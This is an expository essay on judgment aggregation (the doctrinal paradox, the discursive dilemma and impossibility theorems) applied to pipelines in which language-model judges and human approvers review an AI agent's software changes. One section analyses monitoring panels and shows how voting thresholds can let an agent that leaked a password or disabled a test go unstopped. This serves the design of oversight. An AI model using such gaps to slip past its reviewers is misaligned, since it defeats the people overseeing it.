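# Incoherent collective judgments in pipelines of AI models and human approvers

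## Linked questions, separate reviewers and the doctrinal paradox

A group's judgments are incoherent when they cannot all be true together. Even if every member reasons without fault, a group that settles connected questions one at a time by majority vote may reach answers that contradict one another. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study this problem under the name of judgment aggregation. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, finds it in juries, expert panels, legislatures and company boards. AI models now do some of this work, alongside people or in place of them, and the problem can still arise because it comes from how the answers are combined.

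### Pipelines of reviewers

Here, a pipeline is a setup where models and people judge parts of a question and a fixed rule turns their answers into a final yes or no. A reviewer is any person or model in the pipeline that judges part or all of the question.

Some pipelines are panels of model judges. To decide whether a chatbot's answer is fit to send, a company has several language models mark it on criteria such as accuracy and safety, and a short program converts the marks into pass or fail. Other pipelines are approval chains for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, largely on their own. One agent does the work, other agents check it, and a human approver has to sign it off. Organisations also divide some assessments among specialists. One reviewer takes the statistics, another takes the legal questions, and possibly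 nobody reads the whole file.

In all of these the smaller questions bear logically on the final one, and the combining takes place outside any reviewer's head.

In the running example, an AI agent has written a change to a company's software. Two models, A and B, and a human engineer, H, review it. The company deploys the change if and only if it is correct (it does what the task requires), secure (it opens no way in for attackers) and within the requested scope (it changes nothing outside the task). These three sub-questions are the premises, and whether to deploy is the verdict, which the theoretical literature calls the conclusion. If deployment also requires H's signature, H is the approver as well as a reviewer, but for now H has one vote, like A and B.

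### Two premises, three reviewers

Suppose all three agree that the change is within scope but disagree on whether it is correct and secure. A answers yes on both. B answers yes on correctness but no on security, because an attacker might be able to run commands through an input field. H answers yes on security but no on correctness, because H thinks the change mishandles dates at the end of February.

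| | Correct? | Secure? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| H | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

Each reviewer's answers are logically consistent. Under the company's rule, there are only four consistent ways to fill in a row: yes to everything, or no to deployment with a no to the first premise, the second or both. A, B and H each answered in one of these ways, but the majority answers in the bottom row fit none of them. The majority holds that the change is correct and secure but that the company should not deploy it, even though those were the only remaining requirements for deployment.

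The majority judgments are inconsistent because no reviewer belongs to all three majorities. A and B form the majority on correctness, A and H on security, and B and H on refusal. B is outvoted two to one on security and H is outvoted two to one on correctness, but each votes to refuse because of their own objection, and those two votes are a majority.

The company's decision therefore depends on which columns its software counts. Under the premise-based rule, the software takes the majority answer on each premise and deduces the verdict from those answers, and the company deploys. Under the conclusion-based rule, the software counts only each reviewer's verdict, and the company does not deploy. The doctrinal paradox occurs when the two rules give opposite verdicts on the same answers.

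When every item on a checklist must hold and both rules use simple majorities, the premise-based rule approves everything the conclusion-based rule approves. If most reviewers want to deploy, each of those reviewers must accept every premise to be consistent, so every premise also has a majority. The premise-based rule also approves some cases that the conclusion-based rule rejects, such as the one in the table.

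### The terms made exact

List sets out the standard vocabulary. Here p means "the change is correct", q means "the change is secure" and r means "the company should deploy it". They are linked by r ↔ (p ∧ q), which reads "r if and only if both p and q". A reviewer's judgment set contains the propositions that reviewer accepts. The set is complete if it answers every question, and consistent if everything in it can be true at once, given the link. A profile consists of every reviewer's judgment set, shown in the first three rows of the example. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one collective judgment set.

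The simplest such rule is majority voting on every question, which accepts a proposition when more than half of the reviewers accept it. Here it produces the inconsistent set {p, q, not r}. The premise-based rule keeps p and q and adds what follows from them, giving {p, q, r}. The conclusion-based rule returns only {not r}.

Both repairs overrule a majority. Dietrich (2012) notes in *Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma* that the premise-based route follows the majorities on the premises and overrides the one on the conclusion, while the conclusion-based route does the reverse. A group that takes the conclusion-based route can stay silent about the premises, or it can adopt premises that fit its verdict even though most members reject one of them. In the software example, silence would leave the agent that wrote the change with a refusal but no agreed defect to fix, because most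 reviewers think the change is correct and most think it is secure.

Only some groups of connected questions carry this risk. According to List's review, they are the ones that allow a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, meaning a set that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. The set {p, q, not r} is an example, because its three members can't all be true together but any two of them can.

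Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a test that is easier to apply to a written policy. Majority voting is safe for a policy if and only if the policy can be written as a set of either-or statements with at most two parts each. The company's rule breaks into three statements, "either do not deploy, or the change is correct", "either do not deploy, or the change is secure", and "either the change is incorrect, or it is insecure, or deploy". Majority voting cannot violate the first two, since everyone who votes to deploy also votes that the change is correct and secure. The third statement has three parts and is the one that fails in the table. So majority voting cannot violate a bare requirement such as "no deployment without a passed test", but it can violate a checklist that is meant to settle the verdict.

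### From courts to a general theory

The paradox takes its name from legal doctrine. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied appeal courts, where several judges decide a case together. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they argued that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, the court will too, but that coherence does not carry over as simply from judges to court. Most writers, List among them, date the paradox to that article. In *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (2012), Mongin says this is a mistake because the paradox first appears in an article Kornhauser published alone in 1992 and becomes central only in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993).

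The example that made it famous is a claim for breach of contract. The defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge of three accepts both points, one accepts only the contract and one accepts only the breach, the same pattern as in the table above. The court can vote on the case as a whole or issue by issue, and the plaintiff wins only if it votes issue by issue.

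As Mongin explains, there are serious arguments for both methods. Voting on the case respects the decision each judge would have reached alone, while voting on the issues ensures that the court's decision rests on the kind of reasons the law allows. Kornhauser and Sager held that neither method is always better, and objected mainly to courts adopting one without thinking. They proposed a "metavote", in which the judges discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are, then vote on which method to use. An automated pipeline usually has no such step. Whoever wrote the code that combines the judgments has already chosen a method, perhaps without realizing there was an alternative.

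Mongin also offers a reading of the court example that is closer to a pipeline. The three judges may have decided separately, leaving a fourth judge, whose role a script fills in a pipeline, to work out later what to make of their decisions. The fourth judge must choose whether to use only their answers on the case or their answers on the issues as well.

According to List, Roberto Vacca published a similar example in 1921, before the American work on the problem. *The forgotten Roberto Vacca* (Spector, 2018) describes him as a lawyer from Genoa with an interest in philosophy who, as far as Spector could find out, never held a university post.

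The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud gave a more general version in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952). He started from the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Guilbaud saw this as one instance of a problem that can arise with any yes-or-no questions, provided there are at least three and logic rules out some combination of answers. In his basic pattern, three voters answer three questions. Each voter says no to a different question and yes to the other two, so each question gets a majority of yeses, even if every voter agrees that the three answers cannot all be yes.

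The software table shows the same pattern if we reverse its last question to "Should the company hold the change back?" A then answers yes, yes, no; B answers yes, no, yes; and H answers no, yes, yes. All three questions pass, so majorities find that the change is correct, that it is secure, and that the company should hold it back.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem from courts to any group that has to give reasons for what it does, including review panels and regulators, and called it the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit published the first formal model and proved that no rule for combining judgments can meet a short list of attractive conditions at once. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) generalized the problem in a similar way in *The Many as One* and suggested speaking of reasons and outcomes instead of issues and cases.

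Mongin insists on distinguishing the doctrinal paradox from the discursive dilemma, though many writers use the names interchangeably. The doctrinal paradox is a clash between two methods of reaching a conclusion from premises. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the collective judgment set, and it doesn't require dividing the propositions into premises and conclusion. In List and Pettit's reconstruction of the court case, the judges also vote on the legal doctrine as a proposition. Mongin doubts that this fits a court, where the doctrine may be more like a command than a claim the judges hold true or false.

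The same doubt applies to the software company. "Deploy if and only if correct, secure and in scope" is a line of configuration that no reviewer votes on, so the doctrinal paradox is the closer description. But the general form appears once the reviewers also judge the policy. Suppose they vote on whether the change has a minor flaw, whether a minor flaw should block a release, and whether to block this release. A votes yes on all three. B sees the flaw but doesn't think minor flaws should block a release, while H thinks they should but sees no flaw, so both vote against blocking. The majority then holds that there is a minor flaw, that minor flaws should block a release, and that the company should not block this one.

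### Incoherent and false

Incoherence is inconsistency among a set of judgments. It is a separate fault from a false verdict, and either can occur without the other.

If B in the first table is right about the input field and H is wrong about the dates, the change is correct but insecure, and the company should not deploy it. The majority's judgments are incoherent, but its verdict against deployment is true, while its judgment that the change is secure is false. If all three reviewers instead overlook the problem with the input field and find no other fault, they answer yes to every question. Their collective judgments are then coherent, but the verdict is false.

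The members of an incoherent set cannot all be true, so at least one is false, but the incoherence does not show which. A repair that restores coherence may therefore change the wrong one. When B is right and H is wrong, the premise-based rule turns the incoherent {p, q, not r} into the coherent {p, q, r}, and the company ships an insecure change. When B and H are both wrong, the same repair gives the right answer, and the conclusion-based rule would hold back a good change.

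*Unpacking the Court* also treats accuracy separately from consistency and coherence. It models each judge's decision as a marble drawn from a bag, white for correct and blue for incorrect. If more than half of the marbles are white and the draws are independent, adding judges makes it more likely that most of the marbles drawn are white. This is a reason to add reviewers, but the basic model has only one question with two possible answers, so a contradiction between answers cannot arise in it.

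Dietrich distinguishes two aims in choosing a rule. The procedural aim is to find a rule that is fair to the participants, for instance by giving each of them equal weight. The epistemic aim is to find a rule that tends to produce true judgments, by a standard of truth independent of the procedure, and this may mean giving more weight to participants who know more. People dispute whether such a standard exists for many political questions. Code review has one, at least for security, because an attacker either can or cannot run commands through that input field.

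## When a pipeline accepts what every reviewer rejects

In the first table, reviewer A at least wanted to deploy the change. If the reviewers also disagree about a third premise, a pipeline that uses the premise-based rule can deploy a change that none of them wants.

### Three objections, none with a majority

This time A's only objection is that the change mishandles dates, and B's only objection is that an attacker could run commands through an input field. H finds the change correct and secure but notices that the agent also rewrote a logging module not mentioned in the task.

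| | Correct? | Secure? | In scope? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| H | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (3–0) |

Under the premise-based rule, the pipeline deploys the change because a majority of reviewers accept each premise, even though all three would have blocked it. This is an unendorsed verdict, meaning one that no reviewer accepts.

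In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes the same pattern in an employee-owned company whose three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts the protection, one doubts the danger and one can't afford the loss. Each issue therefore passes two to one, and a chairperson who derives the decision from those votes will announce a sacrifice that all three oppose. Pettit concludes that a group which makes its collective views consistent in this way risks endorsing something that most of its members, "perhaps even all of them", reject.

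If the software company kept the unanimous refusal and reversed a premise to match, it would have to record the change as incorrect, insecure or out of scope. Each of those findings lost by two votes to one, and the votes give no reason to choose one over the others.

### How many premises it takes

Whether a pipeline can accept what every reviewer rejects depends on the number of premises, k; the number of reviewers, n; and the minimum number of reviewers who must accept a premise for it to pass, m. All k premises must hold for the verdict to be yes. We assume that each reviewer is consistent and that the premises are logically independent, so any combination of yeses and noes on them is possible.

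If a premise passes, at least m reviewers accepted it, so at most n − m rejected it. If all k premises pass, there are at most k(n − m) noes in the whole profile. But a consistent reviewer who rejects the verdict must have said no to at least one premise. For all n reviewers to reject it, the profile must therefore contain at least n noes, which requires

k(n − m) ≥ n.

The inequality is also sufficient. When it holds, we can divide the reviewers among the k premises with no more than n − m assigned to any one premise. Suppose each reviewer rejects their assigned premise and accepts all the others. Then no premise has more than n − m rejections, so every premise passes, but every reviewer has a reason to reject the verdict.

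With three reviewers and simple majorities, m is 2, so a premise can pass with one no vote. Two premises can both pass with at most two no votes in total, so at least one reviewer accepts both and must favour deploying. With three premises, each reviewer can cast one no vote and oppose deploying while every premise still passes, as in the table above.

With five reviewers and simple majorities, a premise can pass with up to two noes. For all five reviewers to reject deployment, each must doubt at least one premise, which takes at least five noes. Two premises can pass with at most four noes in total, but three can pass with six. For example, two reviewers may doubt correctness, two others security, and the fifth scope. The premises then pass 3–2, 3–2 and 4–1, although all five reviewers would refuse to deploy.

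If the company instead requires four of the five reviewers to accept each premise, a premise can pass with at most one rejection. The pipeline can then accept a change that every reviewer rejects only if the checklist has at least five premises. The three-item checklist is therefore safe, but it would stop being safe if the company added two more requirements, such as tests and documentation.

| Reviewers | Acceptances needed per premise | Noes a passing premise can have | Premises needed for an unendorsed verdict |
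|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | impossible |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Adding reviewers doesn't stop a pipeline from accepting what every reviewer rejects if simple majorities still decide each checklist item. The problem arises when every item passes even though each reviewer rejects at least one. On a panel with an odd number of members, this can't happen with two items, because if both pass, there is always at least one fewer rejection than there are reviewers. With three items, it can happen on any such panel of three or more. Longer checklists require larger majorities to prevent it. With ten items, more than 90% of the reviewers would have to accept each one, which would let a tenth of them block any item.

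The same inequality follows from a more general theorem. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) study rules that accept a proposition when enough people accept it, where "enough" may differ between propositions. They prove that such a rule is always consistent if and only if, for every minimally inconsistent set of propositions, the thresholds add up to more than n(s − 1), where s is the number of propositions in the set. In the checklist, the relevant set contains the k premises and "do not deploy". If each premise has threshold m and "do not deploy" has threshold n, so that the group is committed to refusing only when everyone refuses, the condition becomes km + n > nk, or equivalently k(n − m) < n. A contradiction is possible exactly when this inequality fails.

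Dietrich and List's theorem allows different thresholds, so it also covers checklists that treat some items more strictly than others. The company can add up how many noes each premise can receive and still pass, then compare the total with the number of reviewers. If all three reviewers must accept security but two are enough for correctness and for scope, the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. This is less than the number of reviewers, so any change that passes has at least one supporter.

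All of this concerns what can happen. How often it does depends on how the reviewers' doubts are spread over the premises.

### Alarms that nobody can set off

A checklist approves something if every item holds, whereas an alarm should usually sound if any one of several faults is present. With an alarm, the paradox appears as a missed warning.

Suppose A, B and H watch the agent while it works. The pipeline is supposed to stop the agent if it has leaked a password, disabled a test or edited files outside the task. A sees only a leaked password, B only a disabled test and H only an edit outside the task, so all three think the pipeline should stop the agent. But the script counts a fault as real only when two reviewers report it, and each fault has only one report, so the agent carries on.

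Pettit takes a smaller case of this kind from Kornhauser and Sager. A court must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the last believes neither. Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but neither ground has a majority. If there were a third ground, accepted only by the last judge, all three would favour a retrial, but the court would still deny it if the judges voted on each ground separately.

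A similar count applies to alarms. If there are k kinds of fault and each needs m reports to raise the alarm, up to m − 1 reviewers can report each kind without effect. All n reviewers can therefore want the alarm and not get it if and only if k(m − 1) ≥ n. With three reviewers and two reports needed, this takes three kinds of fault. With five reviewers and four reports needed, it takes only two, although the same four-of-five threshold made approvals safer by raising the number of premises needed for an unendorsed verdict to five. A higher threshold makes it harder for the pipeline to approve a change against everyone's wishes, but easier for it to ignore an alarm that everyone wants to raise. If one report is enough, the pipeline never misses an alarm that any reviewer wants, but it also stops the agent whenever a reviewer reports a fault by mistake.

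Nuclear engineers have faced this choice when wiring reactor shutdown systems. In CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, a shutdown system has three channels that each measure several quantities, such as boiler level, coolant pressure and neutron power. *Nuclear Safety and Reliability* (Meneley, 2003) describes two ways to wire the channels together. With "local coincidence", the reactor shuts down only if two of the three channels measure the same quantity out of range. With "general coincidence", any two channels can shut it down, even if one responds to the boiler level and the other to the neutron power. Local coincidence is a premise-based rule and general coincidence a conclusion-based one. Under local coincidence, the reactor keeps running even if each of the three channels measures a different quantity out of range.

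According to Meneley, local coincidence avoids needless shutdowns better than general coincidence does, but is less reliable at shutting the reactor down when it should. Some early CANDU units used it in one of their two shutdown systems because needless shutdowns reduce electricity production, and the target was fewer than one a year. Modern equipment causes so few needless shutdowns that engineers can now use general coincidence in both systems. Engineers could choose between the two designs because they knew the consequences of each kind of error and could measure how often their sensors caused false alarms. A company that has just connected three language models to an agent's activity log may lack both kinds of information.

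The reactor example also suggests why reviewers might each report something different in practice. The CANDU requirements call for at least two measured quantities that can each reveal any given fault, so one accident should produce several symptoms. A single piece of misbehaviour by an agent could likewise leave several traces, with each reviewer noticing a different one.

### Giving each specialist the last word

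Under majority voting, a premise can pass only if most reviewers believe it, but a pipeline of specialists doesn't require even that. Suppose the company leaves correctness entirely to A and security entirely to B, and that both agree the change is within scope. A also has an opinion on security, and B has one on correctness, but the pipeline doesn't use them.

| | Correct? (A decides) | Secure? (B decides) | Deploy? |
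|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| Pipeline | yes | yes | yes |

Two reviewers and two disputed premises are now enough to produce a verdict that neither reviewer endorses. With majority voting, two reviewers could never produce such a verdict, because both would have to agree to form a majority.

If H joins with sole authority over scope, the pipeline's decisions can differ even more from its reviewers' judgments. If each of the three reviewers approves only their own premise and rejects the other two, the pipeline deploys the change even though two of the three reject each premise and all three oppose deployment. A majority vote on any of the premises, or on deployment itself, would have blocked the change.

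*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that no way of combining the answers removes this conflict. The name comes from a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen, in which individual rights conflict with the principle that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. In the paper's version of Sen's example, two men called Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read the book and, if he does, wants Prude to read it too, because Prude's disgust would add to his enjoyment. Prude would rather neither of them read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too so that he knows what is in it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, Lewd does and Prude doesn't, even though both want Prude to read it if Lewd does.

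Their other example is closer to a pipeline. Half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half says yes to its own question and no to the other half's, and every member denies that there will be warming. But if the committee follows its experts on both questions, it must conclude that there will be warming.

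The theorem sets three conditions on rules that always give consistent results. Such a rule must work for every profile of complete and consistent answers, give at least two people the last word on at least one question each, and accept whatever everyone accepts. Dietrich and List prove that no such rule exists if the questions are connected, which means that for any two of them, some answers to the two clash once we fix suitable answers to other questions. If the questions aren't connected, such a rule exists.

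The company's checklist is connected, and it makes the proof easy to follow. Suppose all the reviewers agree that the change is in scope and that the company should not deploy it. A thinks the change is correct but insecure, B thinks it is secure but incorrect, and H agrees with one of them. Because A has authority over correctness and B over security, the group must answer "correct" and "secure". It must also accept the unanimous answers, "in scope" and "do not deploy". Together, these four answers contradict the policy.

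Replacing A with a panel of correctness models and B with a panel of security models doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and List prove the same result for any two groups with no member in common, even if each group prevails only when all its members agree.

A pipeline can avoid overriding a unanimous rejection in three ways, each of which limits what reviewers may think or what authority they may have. First, a reviewer can defer to the others on their questions. If B adopts A's answer on correctness and H's on scope, B's verdict follows from the same answers that the pipeline uses, so B supports the pipeline's verdict. Only one reviewer needs to defer. Second, a reviewer can hold no view on the questions that belong to others. If A has passed the change as correct and has no opinion on its security or scope, A has no ground for rejecting deployment, so the rejection isn't unanimous. Third,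 designers can give reviewers authority only over questions that don't bear on each other, even indirectly. Dietrich and List think this is rarely possible in real decisions, and it is impossible for two premises of one checklist, since both bear on the same verdict.

### What it means that nobody endorsed the verdict

When reviewers have no opinion outside their own field, a change can go live without anyone having accepted or rejected it as a whole. In that case no one in the pipeline endorsed the deployment, which is also true when all three reviewers voted no, but the two cases call for different responses. A third case looks harmless in the logs but may not be.

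When every reviewer has answered every premise, as in the three-premise table, anyone can work out from each row what verdict a consistent reviewer would have given, even if the pipeline never collected verdicts. An auditor can search past decisions for cases the pipeline accepted although every reviewer's answers implied rejection, and a script could flag such cases before deployment with almost no extra work.

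When each specialist has judged only one premise, there may be no overall verdicts to compare with the pipeline's decision. A checked correctness, B checked security and H checked scope, and none of them has a view on the whole. This is ordinary division of labour, and it leaves open whether the reviewers would have been happy with the result.

A log can show three approvals for a deployment that all three reviewers would reject if they saw the whole case. Suppose A read only the code and the tests, but would have called the change insecure after seeing the server's configuration. B looked for weaknesses without reading the task, which would have shown B that the change solves the wrong problem. H only compared the list of changed files with the request, and would have found both faults by reading the files. The log would look the same if all three would still have approved after seeing the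 whole case.

The only way to find out what the reviewers would have said about the whole case is to show it to them. Giving A all the files is a different test from giving A the files and the other reviewers' answers, because those answers may change A's own. In the three-premise case, A might drop its objection about dates on learning that B and H both checked them and found no mistake, and would then favour deployment. Or A might accept B's objection about the input field and then have two objections. A language model may also answer differently when the question is reworded, or simply on a second run. Its judgment of the whole case may then be a proportion, such as a rejection in seven runs out of ten.

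The impossibility results apply only to judgments that reviewers have made. If nobody has judged the whole, the pipeline has no unanimous verdict to respect or override, and the theorems don't establish whether the reviewers would have objected.

### Why changing the vote does not remove the conflict

Where reviewers do have verdicts, a better way of voting on the premises might never contradict a unanimous verdict. *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) examines when such a way exists.

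They turned the two sides of the doctrinal paradox into general requirements. The first, independence on the premises, is that the group's answer to each premise may depend only on the reviewers' answers to that premise. Majority voting meets this requirement, and so does giving a specialist the last word. The second, unanimity preservation, is that the group must accept any premise or verdict that every reviewer accepts. For the verdict, this is a weaker requirement than the conclusion-based rule, because the group must follow a 3–0 vote to accept but may overrule a 2–1 vote.

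When questions are logically linked in certain ways, almost no rules meet the two requirements. If the group must answer every question, the only rule that does is a dictatorship on the premises, in which one fixed reviewer's answers to the premises always become the group's. Where the premises settle everything else, as in a checklist, that reviewer also determines the verdict. If the group may leave questions open, the only rules that meet the requirements are oligarchies, in which the group accepts an answer to a premise exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it.

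The links matter because a plain checklist has some of them but lacks one. Dietrich and Mongin require a minimally inconsistent set that contains at least three premises. The company's policy supplies such a set: "correct", "secure", "in scope" and "do not deploy". They also require that reversing two premises in some such set makes it consistent, and "incorrect", "insecure", "in scope" and "do not deploy" are consistent. The checklist fails a further requirement, that a chain of steps can lead from any answer on a premise to any other, with each answer forcing the next once we fix suitable answers elsewhere. If the change is in scope and the company should not deploy it, then "correct" forces "insecure". But "insecure" already explains the refusal, so it never forces an answer on another premise, and the chain stops.

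A plain checklist therefore leaves room for threshold rules. With five reviewers, three premises and four acceptances needed, the pipeline respects every unanimous verdict and no reviewer is a dictator. It does this by treating yes and no differently, since a premise needs four yeses to pass but only two noes to fail. Threshold rules like this are ruled out if the company wants all premises treated alike, and yes and no treated alike. Dietrich and Mongin prove that under this stronger requirement the missing link no longer matters, so every such rule that always gives an answer copies one reviewer. Simple majority voting by an odd panel meets the requirement, so it has to fail in some case, and the three-premise table shows one. The result doesn't apply when there are only two premises, which is consistent with the count above, where an odd panel voting by simple majority can't reach an unendorsed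 verdict on two.

The gap also closes if the company asks whether a rejected change should go back to the agent for repair. Suppose the change goes back if it meets at least one of the three requirements and is discarded if it meets none. This question has the structure of an alarm, and it supplies the missing link. If two of the three reviewers must accept each requirement, the company can still deploy a change that every reviewer would block. Requiring all three to accept prevents this. But suppose each reviewer thinks the change meets just one requirement, a different one in each case. All three want to send it back for repair, but no requirement gets three acceptances, so the pipeline discards it.

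No other threshold does better. Respecting unanimity on deployment requires k(n − m) < n, and respecting it on repair requires k(m − 1) < n. The left sides are whole numbers, so each is at most n − 1, and adding them gives k(n − 1) ≤ 2(n − 1). So k is at most 2. With three or more premises, every threshold violates unanimity on either deployment or repair, and the same argument holds if each premise has its own threshold. By Dietrich and Mongin's theorem, rules without thresholds also fail unless they copy a single reviewer or leave some questions open.

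A group can also reject a policy that every member accepts. Dietrich and Mongin suppose that, in the breach-of-contract case, the court decides contract, breach and compensation by three separate majority votes, then works out what its answers imply about the law. If the court accepts contract and breach but denies compensation, it rejects the legal doctrine, even though all three judges accept it.

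### When a unanimous no should lose

One of the conditions has to be dropped, and Mongin (2008) thinks it should be unanimity. Most people would at first want to keep unanimity, because it seems perverse to deploy a change that all three reviewers want to block. But Mongin had weakened independence so that it applied only to the most elementary questions, and still arrived at a dictatorship. He thinks independence is defensible in this weak form, so he blames unanimity for the result, which he compares to cases of "spurious unanimity".

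People are spuriously unanimous when they agree on what to do for reasons that can't be reconciled. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article on his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each expects to win. At least one of them is wrong, and they would not agree if they shared the same information, so their agreement is a poor argument for war.

Agreeing for different reasons is sometimes harmless. If three friends dislike a restaurant, one for its prices, one for its noise and one for its food, they should eat somewhere else, because the choice should serve their preferences. The company, however, wants reviewers' opinions only as evidence about the change.

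In the three-premise case, each reviewer refuses for a reason that the other two reject. If the refusals follow purely from the reviewers' answers on the premises, the 3–0 vote adds no information beyond those answers. For questions with true or false answers, Dietrich and List argue that the choice between expert authority and unanimity depends partly on which is better at finding the truth. That in turn depends on how competent experts and non-experts are on each question, and on whether their judgments are independent. If B is a model trained to find security holes and is hopeless at judging whether code does its job, B's vote to reject a change as incorrect is weak evidence, even when it makes the vote unanimous.

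But this doesn't mean the company should deploy. Suppose each reviewer is right about each premise with probability a, all their errors are independent, and each premise had a 50% chance of holding before the review, independently of the others. After a 2–1 vote for a premise, one yes and one no cancel out, so the premise holds with probability a. All three premises then hold with probability a × a × a, which is about 73% if reviewers are right 90% of the time, 51% if they are right 80% of the time, and 34% if they are right 70% of the time. The deployment that everyone opposes is more likely right than wrong only if reviewers are right more than about 79% of the time. The company should require considerably higher accuracy if deploying an insecure change does more harm than delaying a good one.

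The comparison with the war is also imperfect, because the two sides can't both win, while all three of the reviewers' objections could be true, and any one of them, if true, would justify blocking the change. The reviewers' full positions do conflict, since A thinks the change is secure and B doesn't, but all three may be right to reject it.

Other sets of objections really are incompatible. Suppose A wants to block the change because it sets a time limit too high, B because it sets the same limit too low, and H because of the logging module. If "not too high", "not too low" and "in scope" are separate checklist items, each passes 2–1. The vote against deployment is again 3–0, but A or B must have misread the code, and the vote alone doesn't show which one.

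## Scores, averages and confidence thresholds

A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how sure each reviewer is. B may be almost certain that attackers can use the input field, while A only leans towards calling the change secure, but each has one vote. Many pipelines therefore ask for numbers, such as marks, estimates or probabilities. These record more of what the reviewers think, but the combined numbers can still contradict one another.

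### Three forecasts and one equation

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example from economics. Three experts forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP). All three accept that GDP equals productivity times the number of workers, and each expert's figures obey this equation.

| | Productivity (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
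|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median, or middle value, is the closest thing to a majority vote on a number, because a majority thinks it isn't too high and a majority thinks it isn't too low. Multiplying the median productivity by the median number of workers gives 2,756 billion, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The medians are inconsistent because Expert 3 gives the middle estimate for both productivity and workers but the lowest for GDP. Averages are inconsistent too, since multiplying the first two gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP is about 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List prove that no rule meeting six fairly modest conditions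 can always avoid such inconsistencies when a constraint links three or more quantities in this way.

They credit the idea to Carl Andreas Claussen and Øistein Røisland, economists at Norway's central bank. *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma* (2005) begins with an even smaller case, in which a policy variable must equal the square of one estimate. Three people estimate −1, 0 and 1. Squaring the median estimate gives 0, but if each person squares their own estimate, the results are 1, 0 and 1, and the median is 1.

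They also worked out when the group's conclusion is sure to match the formula applied to the group's premises. Averages are sure to match only if the formula is linear, meaning that it multiplies each premise by a fixed weight and adds the results. Medians are sure to match with a single premise if the formula only rises or only falls. With two or more premises, medians can fail to match even when the formula is addition. If three people give the pairs (2, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 2), both medians are 2 and add up to 4, but the three totals are 5, 5 and 3, with a median of 5.

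### Why averaging breaks a product

The gap between the two averages has an exact size. Suppose each reviewer i gives a probability aᵢ that the change is correct and bᵢ that it is secure, and everyone agrees that it is in scope. Suppose also that every reviewer regards the two premises as independent in the sense used in probability theory, so that learning whether one holds gives no information about the other. (This is a relation between premises, unlike the independence requirement on voting rules.) Each reviewer then puts the probability of a sound change at aᵢbᵢ. Writing ā and b̄ for the averages, we can multiply out

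(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) = aᵢbᵢ − ābᵢ − b̄aᵢ + āb̄.

When we average over the reviewers, the last three terms become −āb̄ − āb̄ + āb̄, or −āb̄. Therefore

average of aᵢbᵢ = āb̄ + average of (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄).

The final term, the covariance, is positive when reviewers who rate one premise above average tend to rate the other above average too, and negative when they tend to rate the other below average. In the GDP table it is about −74 billion, which is the whole gap between 3,090 and 3,016.

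Now let two reviewers disagree about where the risk lies.

| | Correct | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The product of the averages is 0.36, the covariance is −0.09, and the average of the products is 0.27. If the pipeline passes every premise with an average above 0.5, both premises pass and the company deploys a change that each reviewer thinks has a 27% chance of being sound.

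The disagreement between A and B causes only part of this error, the step from 0.27 to 0.36. The threshold causes the larger step, from 0.36 to "yes". If A and B had both given 0.6 to both premises, they would have agreed that the change was probably unsound, and the pipeline would still have deployed it.

The covariance can also be positive. If A gives both premises 0.9 and B gives both 0.3, their verdicts are 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. Multiplying the average premise scores still gives 0.36. The premise-based rule can therefore be stricter than the conclusion-based one when judgments are probabilities, which never happens with yes-or-no votes on a checklist.

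### Two ways to pool probabilities

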